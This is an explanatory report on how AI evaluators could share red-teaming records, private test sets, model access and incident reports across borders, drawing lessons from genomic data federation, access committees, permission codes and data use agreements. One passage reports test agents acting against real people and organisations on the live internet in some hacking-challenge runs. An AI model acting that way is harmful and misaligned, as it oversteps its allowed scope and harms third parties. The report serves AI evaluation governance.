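# Sharing sensitive AI evaluation data across borders without pooling it: what genomic data networks can teach

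## What do AI evaluators need to share, and why not pool it in one place?

AI evaluators test what AI models can do, what harm they could cause and how well their safeguards hold. They include developers, government institutes and independent organisations in many countries, and much of what they produce is too sensitive to publish. Genomic researchers faced a similar problem almost twenty years ago. They wanted to study DNA data from several countries together, but privacy law and patients' consent forms limited where the data could go. They built a system of controlled access, with contracts, machine-readable permissions, secure computing platforms, activity logs and committees that vet applicants. Some of that system may suit AI evaluators, who have only begun to build their own.

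A case from 2026 shows the difficulty for AI evaluators. On 7 April, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own cyber tests on it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A British institute thus held results about an American model, and the European Union had good reason to want them checked.

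The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted access to the model itself rather than the UK's records, and waited months for it. Quartz (2026) reported that Commission officials flew to San Francisco in May to press for access, while Anthropic said the US government had to approve access for any foreign government. In June the US government made Anthropic block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, but the Commerce Department soon lifted the restriction, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offered access had still not come through, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). According to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), ENISA was testing by September, but the model was Mythos 5, a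 later version than the one the UK had examined. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out. Different versions can give different results, so outsiders could not tell whether ENISA's tests would confirm the British findings or measure something else.

To reproduce the British result, ENISA would have needed the UK's test questions, its records of what the model did, the same version of the model, and details of any problems during the testing. Each of these is held by a different party and would cause different harm if it leaked.

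### Four kinds of material

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully or get round its safeguards, so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. It produces records of the prompts that worked, the model's answers and the testers' notes. These records are usually scattered across organisations. The commitments examined in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cover red-teaming by both a company's own staff and independent experts, so two or more organisations may hold results on one model. If the records leak, the public bears most of the harm, because a jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards) works for anyone who reads it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute likened full disclosure to giving the public a playbook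 for attacking the model. Sharing the records with the right people is still useful, because the developer needs them to fix the weakness, and once it is fixed they are less useful to an attacker.

A private test set consists of evaluation questions kept secret by the evaluator that wrote them, so that nobody can train a model on them. A leak wastes the evaluator's work and hurts everyone who relies on the scores. If the questions concern weapons or cyberattacks, a leak can also give strangers dangerous instructions.

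Exposure destroys a test set's value, because a model trained on the questions can score well without the ability they were meant to measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which score inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. Merely using the test can expose it, since a question sent through a developer's ordinary interface reaches the developer in plain text. The developer may promise to keep no logs but, as the paper points out, could break that promise by accident.

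Model access is the ability to examine the model itself, and the developer controls it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
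- White-box access opens the whole system, including the internal activations and the ability to train the model further.

Giving evaluators more access to a model improves their tests but makes a leak more harmful. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities alone, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. They judge leaks by evaluators unlikely and think ordinary safeguards from other industries would contain most of the risk. Several evaluators can query the same model without using it up, but nobody can take back a stolen copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

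This problem largely disappears for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two institutes in different countries can run the same tests on identical copies. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evaluators still have to ask permission for the newest closed models.

An incident report describes harm, or a near miss, that an AI system caused. Whoever ran the system usually holds the facts, and that can be the tester. The UK's AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* of August 2026 that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. A leaked report can embarrass the organisation, expose the victims or show an attacker where to strike. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the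 UK and US AISI share*, worried that detailed accounts of break-ins at AI companies would reveal weaknesses that thieves could use to steal a model. Unlike a test set, though, an incident report is useful only when other people read it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers tell each other about incidents and near misses so that all of them learn from each failure. As a precedent for cooperation, it cites an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models.

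### Three ways to arrange the sharing

*Federated, governed, and interoperable?* (Tangaro, Chiara and colleagues, 2026) compares, from a European point of view, the three basic designs that genomic researchers have tried.

In a central archive, the organisations that collect data deposit copies in one repository. Researchers apply for a dataset, and a data access committee decides whether each named applicant may use it for the stated purpose. Approved researchers receive the files and analyse them on their own systems. The European Genome-phenome Archive works this way and holds more than 20,000 terabytes. Its American counterpart is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, run by the National Institutes of Health.

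A shared computing platform keeps the data and the analysis tools together in one cloud, where researchers log in to work. The data move into the platform once and stay there. The main American example is AnVIL, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute runs on a commercial cloud. A platform is called a trusted research environment when users are not meant to take the data away. Genomics England runs one for British genomic and clinical records.

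Federated access leaves the data with the data holder, the organisation that keeps them and is responsible for them. Users send approved queries or analysis code to the holder and receive only the results. European countries are building the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, a network of national nodes, on this model. With federated access in the Mythos case, ENISA would write a query such as "in what share of runs did the model complete the attack, and at which step did it fail?", UK AISI would run it over its own transcripts, and ENISA would receive the figures without the transcripts.

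Real systems combine these designs. Tangaro and colleagues describe a researcher who finds a dataset in a central catalogue, gets permission from a national node and then runs the analysis in a secure cloud environment. An AI network could likewise keep a shared list of which institute has tested which model and leave the sensitive records where they are.

### The case for pooling

Genomic researchers relied on archives for years because pooling data in one place has real advantages. An archive's operator can require every depositor to describe data in the same way, whereas the members of a federation have to negotiate a common format and then keep to it. Two AI institutes can report different scores for one model because they used different settings, different instructions to the model or different graders, and a common deposit form would at least record those differences. As Tangaro and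 colleagues observe, federation moves the work of describing data consistently from one curator to every member, and a small institute may have nobody to spare for it.

Responsibility is also easier to assign with a central archive, because its operator has to answer for any leak. In a federation, the fault might lie with the data holder, the body that coordinates the network, the service that checked the researcher's identity or the researcher's employer. Tangaro and colleagues report that the law may not make clear which of them is liable.

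Pooling also makes analysis simpler. An analyst with all the red-teaming transcripts in one place could notice that the same trick works on models from four companies, while one who had to request them from four places would need to know beforehand what to ask for. Thurnherr adds that sharing in general helps institutes avoid repeating one another's work and exposes companies to fewer conflicting demands from different governments.

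### The case against

Company confidentiality is the most immediate obstacle. Institutes often depend on developers' goodwill for access, and Thurnherr warns that a company may stop providing information if it is shared too widely. By default, she would keep pre-release results, early access to models and proprietary details out of the international network, though an institute might still share them with one trusted ally. Developers guard their weights even more closely. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so the evaluator could keep its test secret.

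The risk that attack methods will be misused depends more on how many people can read them than on where they are stored. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and some evaluation methods are dangerous in themselves because they are techniques for drawing out a model's most harmful abilities. The Canadian institute would let evaluators share jailbreak findings with developers and trusted government bodies but not with the public. A small, well-guarded archive could satisfy that rule, but it would be hard to satisfy with an archive open to dozens of staff at every institute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) forecast this problem early, predicting that institutes would want to exchange datasets of dangerous responses and would have to set up secure systems to do so.

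The strongest argument against pooling test sets is contamination. Every copy is another chance for the questions to reach a developer's training data, and if developers belong to the pool, they can see the questions from the start. A pool also encourages members to use the same questions, so one leak would spoil every member's tests. The Canadian institute proposes that evaluators withhold a large proportion of each test set, but says the right amount is still under debate.

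National security concerns can interrupt any sharing arrangement. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October. If sharing between two close allies can be interrupted for several weeks, governments that trust each other less are unlikely to deposit their most sensitive findings in a common archive abroad. Federated access would not have prevented the interruption, because a data holder under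 government instruction can refuse a query as easily as a deposit. But the holder would have kept its data, which is probably what makes governments willing to join at all.

A central archive is also a single point of failure. One break-in could expose every member's attack methods and test questions, and one government could close the service for everyone by withdrawing funds or permission. The hosts of the genomic archives pay for all storage and curation, and Tangaro and colleagues note doubts about whether that can last as the volume of data grows.

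These objections are strongest for test sets and access to closed models, weaker for red-teaming results, and weakest for incident reports, which an organisation can strip of names and technical detail before sending them on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a few common fields for incident reports, covering what happened, which systems were involved and how severe the harm was. It also lists the boundary between confidential and public information as something countries still have to settle.

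Governments have a forum for settling this question, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members include the UK, the EU and the United States, whose testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After the Network's 2025 meeting in San Diego, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed what evaluators should and should not share among the unresolved questions. The Canadian advice was one member's answer, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarized as a case for maximum transparency with selective disclosure.

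### Why genomics is the comparison

Like AI evaluation data, genomic data are sensitive, legally tied to particular places, and most useful when combined. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives genetic data special protection, and member states interpret the rules differently, so researchers may be free to share a dataset in one country but unable to move the same dataset out of another. Yet a doctor who finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA needs to know how common it is in large populations, and she cannot learn that from one hospital's records. The need to combine data despite these limits pushed researchers towards federated access and led the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) to write common standards for data sharing.

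The comparison with genomic data has limits. A genome belongs to a person, who may have consented to some uses and not to others, while a red-teaming transcript mostly concerns a company's product. Company contracts and government requests, which can change within weeks, set many of the rules for evaluation data that data protection law sets for genomes. A private test set also becomes less informative after a hundred researchers have studied it, but a genome does not. Finally, arrangements for sharing genomic data protect it from the people who query it, whereas AI evaluators often need to protect the queries as well.

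## How does a researcher analyse genomes held in another country?

Suppose a geneticist in Lisbon is studying juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a joint disease in children. She suspects that one DNA variant raises the risk, but her hospital has too few patients to show it. The genomes she needs are in Finland, Germany and Norway. She has to find suitable datasets, apply to use them, get a committee's approval and log in. Then she runs her code where the data are held, waits while someone inspects the output, and combines the results from the three countries.

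The standards body GA4GH has written technical standards for most of these steps. Each standard is already in use somewhere, but combining them into one process that works across borders is harder. Tangaro and colleagues still call seamless cross-border analysis an aspiration.

### Finding the data

The researcher cannot browse the genomes before she has permission, so she needs another way to learn whether a dataset is worth applying for. Beacon, a GA4GH standard, lets outsiders ask narrow questions about a database. In the first version, she could ask whether any genome in the database had a particular variant and get a yes or no. The second version allows more detailed questions and lets the holder decide how much detail to return. An anonymous visitor might get a yes, while an approved researcher gets a count or a list of matching cases. Even yes-or-no answers carry some risk, because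 attackers have used them to work out whether a known person is in a database.

GA4GH's *2025 Annual Report* describes a prototype from the International Fetal Genomics Consortium. The consortium loaded it with the genomes of 750 fetuses with structural anomalies and the genomes of their parents. A researcher can search for, say, male fetuses of a certain age with a certain anomaly. She receives the number of matching records, their identifiers and links to them, but the records stay on a separate platform.

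A researcher can also search several databases with one query. The Federated Variant-Level Matching project uses the second version of Beacon to connect four research platforms for rare diseases and one commercial platform for clinical laboratories. A doctor who has found an unusual variant can search all five to learn whether anyone else has seen it.

Many databases offer a middle tier between open data and individual genomes. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, call it registered access. The researcher signs in, her university vouches that she is a genuine researcher, and she accepts the terms of use. She can then see more detailed summaries than an anonymous visitor, without applying for each dataset.

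### Applying to the committee

Individual genomes are under controlled access, which means that the Lisbon researcher must send a request to the data access committee for each dataset. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, describe three things that committees generally check:

- whether the proposed research falls within the permitted uses of the data;
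- whether the applicant is qualified and allowed to have access;
- whether the project has the ethical and regulatory approvals it needs.

They also point out that committees have no procedural standard for carrying out these checks, so two committees can decide the same request differently.

A researcher who needs three datasets may have to make three applications, each judged by different criteria. At the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), the committee responsible for a dataset keeps ownership of it and makes every decision about access, while the archive stores and distributes the files, as EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, explains. Voisin and colleagues counted 1,349 committees using the EGA in 2021. Some federations have a central portal or a joint committee instead, but Thorogood, Rehm and colleagues (2021), in *International federation of genomic medicine databases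 using GA4GH standards*, note that their members then give up some of their independence.

Waiting times vary widely. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019), by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, put a straightforward application at two to three months. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. Committees can be much quicker. *Recurrent intra-tumour heterogeneity is a hallmark of metastatic prostate cancer* (2026) gives an average response time of 14 business days for its dataset at the EGA. That figure covers only the committee's answer. The researcher's university must also sign a data use agreement, and its lawyers may take longer than the committee.

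### Matching codes

Committees spend much of their time interpreting the wording of consent forms. In *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021) give the example of a form that forbids "commercial use". Some committees took this to exclude companies, and others to exclude any applicant with a commercial purpose.

GA4GH created the Data Use Ontology (DUO) to try to remove such ambiguities. It lists 25 standard terms, each with a permanent code and a fixed definition, and has separate codes for "not-for-profit organisations only" and "non-commercial use only". Some codes are permissions, which state what a dataset may be used for. The others are modifiers, which add conditions. Five of them, defined here as in EGA's *Data Use Ontology*, would affect the Lisbon request as follows.

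| Code | Name | Kind | Effect on the Lisbon request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO:0000042 | General research use | Permission | Any research purpose fits, including hers |
| DUO:0000007 | Disease-specific research | Permission | Her project must concern the named disease |
| DUO:0000021 | Ethics approval required | Modifier | She must send her local ethics board's approval |
| DUO:0000022 | Geographical restriction | Modifier | She must use the data within a stated region |
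| DUO:0000025 | Time limit on use | Modifier | Her approval lasts a stated number of months |

The disease-specific code needs a second code to name the disease. For juvenile idiopathic arthritis this is MONDO:0011429, from a standard catalogue of diseases.

Suppose the Finnish dataset's codes allow general research use and require ethics approval. The German dataset's codes allow only research on juvenile arthritis, require ethics approval, and limit use to Europe and to 24 months. The Lisbon researcher qualifies for both once she has her ethics approval. A colleague in Lisbon who studies asthma qualifies only for the Finnish data. An arthritis researcher in Boston also qualifies only for the Finnish data, because she is outside Europe. If European data protection law applies, she could not avoid this restriction by logging in to a computer in Germany. Thorogood and colleagues note that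 access from abroad counts as an international transfer even when the data stay in a European data centre.

Software can do part of this matching because the permissions form a hierarchy. Disease-specific research is a kind of medical research, and medical research is a kind of general research. A request fits a dataset if its purpose is the same as the permitted one or falls under it. For example, an arthritis project fits a dataset open to all medical research, but a general research project does not fit a dataset reserved for arthritis research.

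The Broad Institute, an American research centre, built a system called DUOS on this logic. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that its algorithm agreed with the human committee on all 51 access requests compared. Two of the four researchers are from the Broad Institute, and 51 requests are too few to rule out a true disagreement rate of up to about 6 per cent. DUOS only makes suggestions, and the committee still decides. Rahimzadeh and colleagues want people to keep judging the hard cases, such as an applicant with no institution or a project that could harm a community. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of committee members around the world, 86 per cent saw better records and easier auditing as a benefit of such software, and 63 per cent expected it to save time.

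DUO is less widely used than its total dataset count suggests. Lawson and colleagues counted more than 200,000 datasets with DUO codes in early 2021, but 203,900 belonged to a Japanese biobank network that treats each sample as a separate dataset. All the other organisations together had about 2,500. The codes covered roughly 96 per cent of the consent terms in the datasets that the Broad team examined, so a committee still has to read the rest. Only 2.6 per cent of the researchers who applied for one group of British cancer datasets in mid-2020 had used the EGA's DUO search tool.

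### Issuing the visa and logging in

Once a committee has approved the request, the computer that holds the data needs a reliable way to confirm the approval. GA4GH provides a portable credential for this, called a passport, which contains signed statements called visas. The GA4GH Passport specification requires four of the parts below in every visa, and requires the fifth, "by", when the visa grants access to a controlled dataset.

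| Part | What it records | In the Lisbon researcher's visa |
|---|---|---|
| type | The kind of statement | "ControlledAccessGrants", a permission to use a controlled dataset |
| value | What the statement concerns | The permanent identifier of the Finnish dataset |
| source | The organisation that made the statement | The Finnish data access committee |
| by | The kind of authority behind the statement | "dac", for a data access committee |
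| asserted | When the organisation made the statement | 2 March 2026 |

Each visa also has an expiry date and a digital signature, which reveals any later change to its contents. Other types of visa record that someone is a genuine researcher, has accepted certain terms, or has a particular role at a university. One type links two accounts belonging to the same person, because a researcher may apply with her university address and log in with another.

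Voisin and colleagues set out how the parts work together. In the Lisbon case, the sequence would be:

1. The committee records its approval in the archive's database.
2. The researcher logs in through a service called a broker, which sends her to her own university's login page to confirm who she is.
3. A visa issuer looks up her approvals in the database, writes them out as visas and signs them.
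4. The broker collects her visas, which may come from several issuers, and puts them into one passport.
5. The platform that holds the data checks the signatures, the expiry dates and its own rules. If anything is missing or unverifiable, it refuses access.

A visa can also depend on another visa. In GA4GH's example, a Stanford academic has permission to use a dataset only while she also has a valid visa showing that she is on Stanford's faculty. If she leaves, Stanford stops confirming her position and the permission lapses, even if nobody tells the data access committee. The permission also expires a year after the committee's decision. Expiry stops new access, but the platform may take a little longer to end a session that is already open.

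Passports carry decisions between organisations, but the specification requires a platform to ignore a passport unless it trusts the broker, the issuer and the committee behind the visa. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard includes no framework for deciding whom to trust. Groups of institutions have to agree on that themselves. Members of the Autism Sharing Initiative, a network for autism research, choose whether to accept approvals from one another's committees. In the Canadian network CanDIG, each institution confirms the identity of its own staff and the others accept this, but each decides who may use its own data.

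Two systems can follow the same standard and still not recognise each other's permissions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) combines several permissions in a single visa of its own design, which GA4GH lists in a public registry of custom types. A platform must ignore any custom type it does not support, so a European platform without software for the NIH type would ignore those permissions.

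### Running the code and checking the output

Thorogood and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with data that stay with the holder. With direct access, the Lisbon researcher logs in to the holder's trusted research environment and views and analyses the data there. With indirect access, she sends her code to the holder, whose staff vet it, run it and return only summary figures, so she never sees the data. Indirect access is safer for the patients, but it makes the analysis harder because she cannot check for odd values or missing records herself and must rely on the holder's staff to tell her about them.

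Holders also take on risks, because they run a stranger's software on their own machines. They can monitor what users do and screen incoming programs, at extra cost. The researcher reveals her question and her code to every holder. Thorogood and colleagues suggest encryption and secure computing when this exposure is a concern.

Finally, the holder's staff or software check each file before it leaves the environment. They look for rows that describe single patients and for counts so small that a reader could guess who the patients are. They would normally release a table showing that 412 of 3,000 patients have the variant, but would block one showing a single patient aged three in a named town. Some platforms, including UK Biobank's, have operated without this check. The environment should also log what the researcher did, because visas are not designed to contain a full audit trail.

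### Combining results without combining data

After three requests, the Lisbon researcher has three small sets of figures. Each contains one site's estimate of how the variant affects the risk of arthritis, along with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the site repeated the study with new patients. A smaller standard error means a more precise estimate.

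To combine the three effects, she would usually weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. A simple average would give a small, noisy study as much influence as a large, precise one.

| Site | Effect | Standard error | Weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100 | 20 |
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.05 | 400 | 40 |
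| Norway | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | | | 600 | 90 |

The combined effect is 90 ÷ 600 = 0.15. Its standard error is one divided by the square root of the total weight, or 1 ÷ √600 = 0.041. A plain average would have given 0.20, but the German estimate gets four times the weight of each of the others because its standard error is half as large, and this lowers the result. If the effects are on the logarithmic scale that geneticists use for disease risk, an effect of 0.15 means that each copy of the variant raises the odds of the disease by about 16 per cent.

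The combined estimate is more precise than any single site's estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is about 0 to 0.20 using the German site alone, and 0.07 to 0.23 using all three sites. Each site had to send only two numbers. When the sites are large and run the same analysis, the result is close to what the researcher would get by analysing all the genomes on one computer.

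The method assumes that the sites measured the same thing in different people, and either assumption can be wrong. If a child was a patient in two of the countries, the formula counts the child twice and the standard error comes out too small. The three sites can find such duplicates only by cooperating, for example by comparing encrypted identifiers.

The method also works badly for very rare variants. If each of three sites has a single patient with the variant, none can produce a usable estimate, though the three patients together might be informative. The sites could still find one another's patients through a service such as Variant-Level Matching and compare the cases.

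### What is running in Europe and the United States

How much of the Lisbon request is possible today depends on where the data are. EMBL-EBI in England set up the EGA in 2008 to store results from a British study of common diseases, and now runs it jointly with the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona. Tangaro and colleagues count more than 9,000 studies in the EGA, which is still mainly a central archive.

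The EGA began to federate because, as *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences* explains, more and more of the data come from national health services instead of research projects, in larger volumes and under stricter limits on leaving the country. In the Federated EGA, a national node stores the data and handles access while the central EGA keeps a common catalogue. The EGA lists nine national nodes. Finland, Germany, Norway, Poland, Spain and Sweden joined in 2022, Portugal in 2023, Canada in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025.

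The first datasets became available through the Federated EGA in March 2024, according to EMBL-EBI, about two years after the first nodes joined. A year later, EMBL's *A federated future to support genomic medicine* still listed federated analysis as something the network was exploring. By then the network had spread storage and permissions across countries, but the Lisbon researcher could not yet use it to run one analysis at all three nodes.

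The European Genomic Data Infrastructure is meant to let researchers analyse genomes held in other countries. It grew out of the 1+Million Genomes declaration by European governments, and its national nodes are to follow common technical and governance rules. In 2023 the project released a Starter Kit with shared software and an environment for testing it. Tangaro and colleagues, whose work the project helped to fund, describe the network in 2026 as still in development. They cite a 2019 article on how Europe could have access to a million genomes by 2022, so the work is several years behind that early hope. A new type of EU legal body might let member states fund the network permanently, but it is not clear that they will use it.

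The American archive dbGaP is also centralised, and a committee at the relevant NIH institute decides on each request. The NIH has moved towards federation mainly by changing how permissions work. It introduced the Researcher Auth Service, a single login and passport service that first drew its visas from dbGaP's approval records. In 2021 several cloud platforms were adapting their software to accept these visas, so that a researcher with one approval could work on any of them. This is less ambitious than the European arrangement, because all the data belong to one country's system and one agency sets the rules.

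### Four children's hospitals

The International Precision Child Health Partnership (IPCHiP) is a better source than large national projects for what a single hospital faces when it tries to join a federation. It links children's hospitals and research institutes in Boston, London, Melbourne and Toronto. The four centres run a joint study, Gene-STEPS, which sequences the genomes of children with epilepsy quickly enough to help with their diagnosis. Each centre has good data from the study but cannot search the others' data. An investigator who wants to know whether another centre has seen a similar case has to ask a colleague there, which the partners call "phone a friend".

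The pilot ran into problems, although federation had looked like the obvious answer and the partners had thought they were ready for it. Lindsay Smith of the partnership described what went wrong in an article that GA4GH published in September 2025, and called the pilot neither a success nor a failure.

Network security was one of the obstacles. To run a program in another hospital's system, the partners needed open ports, the entry points through which a computer accepts connections from the internet. Hospitals that store patient records often cannot allow them, and the upgrades that would make them safe can cost too much. A hospital could instead put the sharing software in an isolated cloud, but then it would have to copy its data there, and Smith asked whether that still counts as federation.

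Getting permission was also a problem. Some sites had no central data access committee, so when a request arrived nobody knew who should deal with it. GA4GH's standards do not help here, because a visa records a decision that a committee has already made.

The partners had also not settled who would pay for the computing, or how, when a researcher in Toronto starts an analysis on a computer in Melbourne. They could not estimate the costs until they had agreed on what each analysis was supposed to do. Programmers at the four sites preferred different languages for writing analyses, and clinicians without programming skills needed a simpler interface, which limited the questions they could ask.

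Finally, the partners were not sure that the four sites stored their data in a form that would let one complex query run on all of them. This is perhaps the most telling problem, because the centres were collaborating on a single study of one group of diseases. Smith's account is one participant's and gives no costs or timings, but it is useful evidence because organisations seldom publish descriptions of pilots that stalled.

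### Who does the harmonising

Harmonising data means making records from different places comparable by using the same disease names, units and rules for who counts as a patient. In a federation, each site must convert its own data to the common format and update them when the format changes. Three sites need three conversions whether they form a federation or send their data to a central archive, but a federation needs a trained person at each site, while an archive could employ one for all three. The advantage of federation is that the people converting the data know how their hospital collected them and what an ambiguous entry probably means.

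A small mistake in the conversion can ruin a result. At any position in the genome, people may have one of two letters, say A or G, and a site can measure the effect of either. Switching letters reverses the sign of the effect. Suppose the German site counts Gs while the other two count As. Its estimate becomes −0.10 with the same standard error, and the combined effect falls from 0.15 to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who had all the data could spot the error quickly.

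With only three summary figures, she would see that one site's figure conflicts with the other two, and she would have to ask its staff why. Subtler differences, such as a site including patients whose arthritis began in adulthood, might not show up at all. Thorogood and colleagues list this inability to compare data across sources as a drawback of federation, and add that pooling has long pushed researchers to standardise.

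Federated analysis works on a large scale where the sites have already converted their data to a common structure. Each site can then run the same code and send back only aggregate results. *Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses* draws on a study of 52 databases that worked this way. It comes from a research community that works mostly with health records, not genomes. By 2024 about 550 databases worldwide had made the conversion, including more than 200 in Europe that did so between 2019 and 2024 through the European Health Data and Evidence Network. The IPCHiP partners tried to link their systems first, without the years of preparation this community had done.

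Genomic data have no equivalent that everyone has adopted. Tangaro and colleagues report that the German national archive, which is also that country's Federated EGA node, recently compared its descriptions of data with the EGA's and with GA4GH's standards. They agreed in many places but differed in terminology and level of detail. GA4GH has a similar problem with its own products. It reported that several sessions at its April 2026 meeting in Montreal dealt with the risk that its working groups were using incompatible formats.

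The standards also need an organisation to maintain them. GA4GH has 23 staff and spends about $3.4 million a year. Nearly all of the money comes from Canada, Britain and the United States in roughly equal parts, and GA4GH's annual report describes future British and American funding as uncertain.

The sites that harmonise their data often don't get the benefit. A hospital pays for converting its data, for security and perhaps for computing, while a researcher elsewhere gets the publication. Thorogood and colleagues expect a federation to cost more in total than a central database, because each site repeats much of the same work. Although they support the federated approach, they recommend it only where law or technical limits prevent pooling and the data holders have the money and a clear mandate to share.

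They also propose, as a compromise, pooling data within each country, where the legal obstacles are smaller, and federating only between countries. The Pan-Canadian Genome Library is taking this route. It encourages projects to store their data centrally but allows separate nodes for datasets that must stay under local control. A foreign researcher would then usually deal with one national system, and a small hospital would not need to run its own node.

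## What does a genomic data use agreement require, and when does national law override it?

After a committee approves the Lisbon researcher's request, her university must still sign a data use agreement. This contract sets out what she may do with the data, how she must protect them and when she must delete them. It matters most when she downloads a copy, because the data holder can no longer see what she does with it.

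Two widely used agreements are NIH's Data Use Certification, which covers dbGaP and the agency's other controlled repositories, and the Material Transfer Agreement of UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. The table compares the terms NIH has used since 25 January 2025 with those in UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022).

| Clause | NIH | UK Biobank |
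|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Lead researcher, institution and NIH | Institution and UK Biobank |
| Purpose | The project in the request, for one year at a time | The approved project, for three years at first |
| Onward sharing | Only with people NIH has approved | Only with the institution's own staff, affiliates and data processors |
| Security | The American standard NIST SP 800-171 | A general list of measures, including a written security policy |
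| Breaches | Notice within 24 hours, written report within three working days | Notice within 24 hours, even of a near miss |
| Deletion | All copies, except an encrypted minimum that backs up published results | All supplied data, with written confirmation |
| Audit | No separate right, but NIH may investigate incidents | After a suspected serious incident, at most once a year |
| Sanctions | Loss of access to all controlled NIH genomic data | Termination, an indefinite ban on the institution, reports to funders and regulators |

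The institution signs because it employs the researcher, runs the servers and will still exist if she leaves. NIH (2008) already required both the institution and the researcher to sign. NIH also wants the lead researcher to be a permanent employee at about professorial level, so a student can use the data only under someone else's supervision. At UK Biobank the lead researcher is not a party and signs only to confirm that she has read the terms. Her institution takes full responsibility for what she does. A Ugandan agreement from UMIC also explicitly makes the institution liable and not the individual.

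The purpose clause limits use of the data to one project. An NIH applicant describes her project in a paragraph or two, and NIH publishes the description with her name. To study a new question, she must submit a new request, even when the data are already on her server. If she moves to another university, she must close the project, delete the data and apply again from the new one.

The ban on onward sharing also covers collaborators. Before a researcher can send data to a colleague at another university, the colleague has to make his own request to NIH, with the same project title and description. The ban extends to some data the researcher has produced herself, such as a dataset in which software has filled in missing genetic letters. UK Biobank lets an institution hire an outside company for specific computing tasks if it first checks the company's record. The agreement gives Cambridge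 Analytica, the political consultancy involved in the Facebook data scandal, as an example of a company that would fail this check.

The audit clauses are weak. UK Biobank relies mostly on researchers to state each year that they are complying, and it can suspend their access if the statement is late. Auditors from NHS Digital, which supplied health records to UK Biobank, once suggested that it consider auditing the companies that received its data. UK Biobank then set a goal of introducing audits of research institutes and suppliers. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office recommended that NIH actively check whether researchers follow its rules on human genomic data.

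UK Biobank generally limits an institution's liability to the access fees it has paid, which would be £500 for a student project at the current reduced rate. But liability is unlimited if the institution passes data to an unauthorised person, tries to identify a participant, breaks data protection law or causes a security incident. Under NIH's agreement, neither side promises to compensate the other, so NIH's main sanction is to cut off access.

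### What a signature is worth abroad

A contract gives a data holder power over a foreign university that wants to keep its access. The holder can end the project, ban the institution and tell its funders why. The contract can also supply the legal basis for sending the data. UK Biobank's agreement automatically includes standard clauses approved by the British regulator when the receiving institution is in a country whose data protection the UK has not recognised as adequate.

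Suing a foreign institution is harder. English law governs UK Biobank's agreement, and only English courts can hear a claim. Before suing, the two sides must try talks between their representatives, then between senior officers, then mediation, although UK Biobank can ask for an urgent injunction at any point. If it won damages, it would have to enforce the judgment where the institution has its assets. The 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements generally obliges courts in the EU to enforce such judgments. China and the United States have signed the convention but not ratified it, so UK Biobank would depend on local law there.

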